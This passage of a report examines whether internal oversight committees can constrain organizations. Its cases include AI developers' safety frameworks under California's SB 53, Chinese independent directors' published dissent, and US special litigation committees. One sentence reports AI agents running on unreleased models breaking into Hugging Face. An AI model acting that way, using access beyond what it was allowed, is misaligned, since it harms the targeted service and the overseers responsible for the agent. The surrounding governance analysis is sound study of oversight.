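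Other developers promise less than these three, or describe their arrangements less fully. In December 2025 researchers scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against practices standard in industries where accidents can kill many people. All twelve scored poorly. Few set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or specified the level of capability at which they would stop developing a model. Without such limits, a committee has to argue each case from the beginning, usually against colleagues who want to launch. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

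### California's penalty for broken promises

Until 2026, an AI developer could usually ignore its own safety framework without breaking any law written to enforce it. California changed this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they ensure internally that staff follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

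The law does not require a safety committee, let alone one that can stop a release. Suppose one developer promises to release no model without an independent committee's approval, and another promises only to consider experts' advice. If both release a dangerous model against their experts' advice, the first has broken its framework and the second may not have. The law therefore makes strong promises more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken them.

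In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under SB 53, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. The only task the new document explicitly gives the Safety and Security Committee is to oversee important changes to the document itself. It does not mention the committee's power to halt a release, and it refers readers to the older framework for how OpenAI decides on releases. If OpenAI launched a model over the committee's objection, it would break its agreements with the attorneys general, but a lawyer could argue that it had not violated the framework enforceable under SB 53.

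Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The old framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators and covers models that the company uses internally. The new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, and it applies mainly to released models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

OpenAI presents the two documents as complementary, saying that the new one is meant to meet the basic requirements of Californian and European law and that it will continue to use the older one where its practices go further. This leaves the stricter promises with less legal force. The arrangement is still reasonable, and a company that risked a penalty for every ambitious promise might stop making them.

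Some promises in the new document have substance. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risks acceptable. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. However, OpenAI itself decides whether a risk is acceptable, using what the document calls a "holistic judgment", so the state would struggle to prove that a release broke the promise. The state could much more easily prove that a record was missing, or that the committee's signature was missing if the framework required one.

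## What stands behind a refusal: publicity, courts and regulators

OpenAI's safety committee can rely on the company's agreements with two attorneys general. Few committees have such backing, so managers can often ignore a committee's decisions with little consequence.

Suppose a plan is worth $10 million to a company's managers, and the committee objects. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding out, and discovery would cost the managers $50 million, going ahead costs $2.5 million on average, so the managers will ignore the committee. If a new rule makes the objection public and raises that chance to 40%, the average cost is $20 million and they should drop the plan. Committee members face a similar choice, since they may lose a seat or a friendship if they object but may be penalized if they stay silent and the plan goes wrong.

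### Published dissent in China

In 2004 China's securities regulator began requiring listed companies to publish the votes of their independent directors. If an independent director opposes a proposal or abstains, the company must disclose the director's name and opinion and the subject. American companies do not have to publish such votes.

Jiang and colleagues collected the dissenting votes from 2004 to 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour to pass. At least one independent director dissented on 859 proposals, at an estimated 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented, and most of those did so once. Acquisitions and other investments were the most common subject, followed by deals with related parties, such as a loan guarantee for another company the controlling shareholder owns.

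Boards passed 92% of these proposals anyway. A typical board had nine members, three of them independent, so the independent directors could not block a proposal on their own. But publication informed people outside the boardroom. The company's shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market around the announcement, and by more at companies owned mainly by small investors. New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by about 5 percentage points in the following year relative to those at similar companies. Guarantees for related parties' loans fell by about half.

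The regulator nearly always investigated after a dissent. In June 2004, three independent directors of the company Ha Ci voted against deals that its controlling shareholders had proposed. The regulator opened an investigation at once, cited the dissent as the reason, and penalized the company and its chairman.

Some of these companies would have lost credit or faced penalties even without the dissent, because directors object most often at companies already in trouble. Jiang and colleagues compared them with companies in the same industry that had similar profits, but a director may know about problems that do not yet show in profits. Directors may also dissent because they expect an investigation. The fall in loan guarantees is the best sign of constraint, since such guarantees often harm outside shareholders, but banks may have become less willing to accept them.

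### What an objection costs the director

Jiang and colleagues studied who objects by comparing independent directors who voted on the same proposal. When these directors disagreed, about one in three dissented. Directors in their first three-year term, who could still hope for reappointment, were about 5 percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second and last. Social ties to the company's leaders also made dissent less likely. Chief executives and chairmen of other companies dissented least and lawyers most, perhaps because lawyers best understand the legal risk of staying silent. Directors who were mentioned more often in newspapers or sat on more boards were also more willing to object.

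The first-term directors had reason to be careful about dissenting. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of colleagues who had not dissented. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7% against 7.1%).

First-term directors dissented less than second-term directors when Jiang and colleagues compared members of the same board, but not when they compared different boards. They suggest that managers anticipate more objections from second-term directors and hold back dubious proposals. Companies that keep their directors for a second term may also have less for anyone to object to.

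Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other companies' boards than their colleagues did, mostly among directors who were not already well known. That is about one extra seat for every seven dissenters, a small reward for risking the seat a director already has. But Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) found in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation* that Chinese directors who publicly objected tended to lose directorships. They suggest that companies may prefer lax directors, who make it easier for managers to keep control. They studied directors' published opinions, which are separate from votes, so the two results may not conflict directly.

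Protection from punishment may be a stronger motive. When the regulator penalized a company, it also penalized about 44% of the independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate, imprecisely, that dissent reduced a director's risk to about 31%. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* supports this explanation with evidence that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after someone they knew through a shared board was penalized by the regulator for negligence. The effect lasted a long time and was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics.

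### Directors who leave

A director who has lost an argument, or expects to lose one, can also resign. Liu, Huang and Huang, in *More than solely reactive*, compared companies that later corrected their accounts with companies that did not, using data from 2004 to 2020. Audit committee members left the first group more often at every stage: before and during the misstatement, during the investigation, and after the announcement.

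Liu and colleagues interpret the early departures as directors leaving before the problem became public. That is plausible for directors who left while the accounts were wrong, but those who left earlier could not have been reacting to a misstatement that had not yet happened. They may have noticed growing pressure to improve the figures, or their departure may have made it easier to misstate them. Companies in difficulty may also lose directors for unrelated reasons.

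An unexplained departure gives investors little warning. Suppose 2% of companies are misstating their accounts, and that in a given year an audit committee member leaves 15% of those companies and 10% of the others. An investor who hears of a departure should raise the estimated chance of a misstatement from 2% to only about 3%. The committee has also lost the member most likely to object, and the chief executive may influence who replaces them.

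Resignations can be more effective when directors leave together and say why. Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned together and explained their reasons, and Axon paused its Taser drone. Outsiders have almost nothing to act on when a single audit committee member leaves for "personal reasons". When a Chinese director dissents and stays, outsiders learn the director's name, the issue and the director's opinion of it, and the director can still vote at the next meeting.

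### When directors decide whether to sue their colleagues

In the United States, courts directly review the work of one kind of self-staffed committee. If directors harm their company, for example by selling it property at an inflated price, the company can sue them. But the board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder may therefore sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company.

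The board can regain control of the suit by appointing a special litigation committee of directors who have not been accused. The committee hires lawyers, investigates, and decides whether the company should pursue the claim, settle it or ask the court to dismiss it. Its members are judging fellow directors, who may also have recruited them.

The leading case began in 1975, when William Maldonado, a shareholder in the Zapata Corporation, sued ten of its directors and officers. Four years later, the remaining directors appointed two new outside directors and made them the committee's only members. The company declared that the committee's decision would be final. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), the committee soon decided that continuing the suits would harm the company.

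The court let such committees seek dismissal, but a Delaware committee must first prove to a judge that its members were independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for their conclusion. Even then, the judge may decide that dismissal is not in the company's interest and let the suit continue. The court worried that directors might sympathize with accused colleagues without realizing it.

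Other states have different rules. In New York, judges check the members' independence and the quality of the investigation but not the decision itself. Iowa's supreme court refused to defer to such committees at all because it considered the risk of bias too great.

### The Stanford professors

Delaware's test of independence goes further than the stock exchanges' rules about jobs and payments. In January 2001, four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares in it. One of them, chief executive Larry Ellison, sold about $894 million worth. In March the company announced disappointing results, and its shares fell 21% in a day. Shareholders accused the four of trading on inside information.

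Oracle gave the question to two directors who had joined the board after the sales. Both were tenured professors at Stanford, and one was a former commissioner of the SEC. With their lawyers, they interviewed 70 witnesses and concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should not sue.

Strine (2003) refused to end the case in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. One of the accused directors was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee's members. Another accused director had personally given the university $4.1 million and chaired a foundation that had given it $11.7 million. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged it nearly $10 million, and he had been considering giving $170 million for a scholarship programme. The committee's report disclosed only a small part of this.

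Strine accepted that neither professor had to raise money for Stanford or could lose his post for recommending a lawsuit. But he thought it would be hard for them to accuse a fellow professor and two major donors of a serious crime. He ruled that the committee had failed to remove a reasonable doubt about its impartiality, though he did not find that it was biased. Its conclusion may have been right, since a Delaware court later ruled for the defendants without a trial.

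Investment ties can raise the same doubt. In *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al*, McCormick (2026) considered a two-member committee at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company whose directors and officers had sold shares before bad news. The committee spent ten months on a 332-page report that found no merit in the claims. But one member had invested alongside an accused director's venture capital firm at least 50 times since 2019, and during the investigation he emailed the firm asking it to keep him in mind for future deals. McCormick let the suit continue because these connections raised a material question about the member's independence, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate*.

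Delaware judges sometimes accept a committee's advice. In *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation*, the judge heard a committee member testify in person and ended the suit despite noting some flaws.

### How often the committees protect their colleagues

Lawyers long believed that these committees always ask for dismissal. Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, traces much of this belief to a 1982 survey of published court rulings, which found about twenty committees, all but one of which had decided against the suit. By 1988, the count had reached 44 decisions, and only one committee had recommended that the company pursue the claims.

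But a settlement often leaves no published ruling, because neither side has anything to contest. Myers instead searched companies' SEC filings and found 97 decisions from between 1993 and 2006.

| Committee's decision | Cases with a published ruling | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek dismissal of every claim | 20 (74%) | 38 (54%) | 58 (60%) |
| Settle at least one claim | 2 (7%) | 27 (39%) | 29 (30%) |
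| Pursue at least one claim | 5 (19%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (10%) |

The missing settlements explain only part of the old belief. Even among cases with a published ruling, 5 of Myers's 27 committees pursued a claim, compared with 1 of 44 in the earlier count. Committees may have become tougher before the period Myers studied, though he found no clear trend within it.

A committee could still protect its colleagues by settling for a token sum. The median recovery was 0.25% of the company's value when the committee settled, 0.75% when it pursued a claim and zero when it sought dismissal. These sums suggest that decisions to settle or pursue a claim had some substance, but Myers had no comparable group of suits without a committee. He also counted a decision as a settlement even if the committee settled only one claim with one defendant and dropped the rest.

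Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, in *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, reached a less favourable conclusion from 384 committees between 1990 and 2015, finding them biased towards management. Committees recommended dismissal in 43% of cases and recommended settling or pursuing claims in only 12%. In the rest, they usually filed no report. The researchers inferred bias because 40% of the suits nevertheless settled, for a median of about $6 million.

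That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. According to Myers, committees generally write a report when they want a dismissal, so a count of reports could miss many committees that negotiated settlements. Companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. A committee that lets a claim proceed can also be wrong about its merits. A committee at Oracle tried to settle a later suit, over the purchase of the software company NetSuite, and then handed it back to the shareholders to pursue. The remaining defendants won after a ten-day trial, according to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts.

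Krishnan and colleagues' comparison between states is more informative about what courts contribute. Committees were more likely to recommend dismissal where judges gave their work the least scrutiny, and least likely to do so in Delaware suits. We would expect this if directors judged their colleagues more strictly when they knew a court would check. The comparison assumes that the suits were similar from state to state. But Krishnan and colleagues think defence lawyers exploit the differences between states. If so, the lawyers may use committees for different kinds of claims in different states.

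In Myers's data, courts ruled on 32 requests for dismissal, rejecting 10 and granting another two only in part. The chance of a rejection also gave shareholders bargaining power. Of the 53 suits that a committee wanted dismissed and whose outcome Myers could trace, 28 settled.

### Federal rules and the makeup of management

Regulators can also require an organization to change without reviewing each of its decisions. American employers adopted many of their equal opportunity programmes to comply with presidential orders on affirmative action, which required them to recruit and promote more women and minorities. In *Best practices or best guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) used federal data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare the effects of these programmes.

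Some employers made particular people responsible for results, such as by appointing a diversity manager or a task force of managers from several departments. Others trained managers to recognize their biases and gave them feedback, and still others tried to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers. Assigning responsibility did the most to diversify management, according to DCI Consulting's *Study finds affirmative action programs trump diversity training*.

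The task forces were self-staffed committees, made up of managers at the company. Unlike most committees in this report, they had to produce a result, not approve or refuse other people's plans. Their members could also carry out proposals in their own departments. This is some evidence that insiders can change an organization when somebody holds them to a goal. But an employer may have set up a task force because its leaders had already decided to promote different people.

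DCI Consulting presents the findings as evidence that companies still need anti-discrimination regulation. The ranking of programmes alone does not establish this, because an employer can appoint a diversity manager without government pressure. Regulation could still give that manager an argument that colleagues cannot easily dismiss. People also tend to check their own biases when they expect somebody to review their decisions.

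### Paperwork instead of constraint

An organization under outside pressure may learn to relieve it by writing a policy, holding a training session and keeping careful minutes, without changing what it does. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard* describes "the apparent failure of diversity" as a central finding of research on how organizations respond to employment law.

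Kalev and colleagues' results support part of this objection, since training, which is easy to document, did less than making somebody responsible. But they judged the programmes by who held management jobs, so a policy that existed only on paper would not have counted as a success. The better results from assigning responsibility are therefore hard to dismiss as paperwork.

The Oracle and Coinbase committees produced more than 1,400 pages between them, and the judges still refused to end either suit. Long reports help a company less when the court considers who wrote them as well as how thorough they are. New York's judges also examine independence, but once they are satisfied with that and with the quality of the investigation, they cannot reject a poor decision. Bank regulators, too, have often examined only procedure.

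In China, an independent director who fears a penalty can record an objection, let the proposal pass and point to the vote later. The objection lowers that director's risk of a penalty and seems to lower it for the board's other independent directors too. Directors who blocked a proposal seemed to fare better still, but Jiang and colleagues had too few such cases to be sure. If the regulator gives about as much credit for a failed objection as for a successful one, directors have little extra reason to gather the votes to block a proposal.
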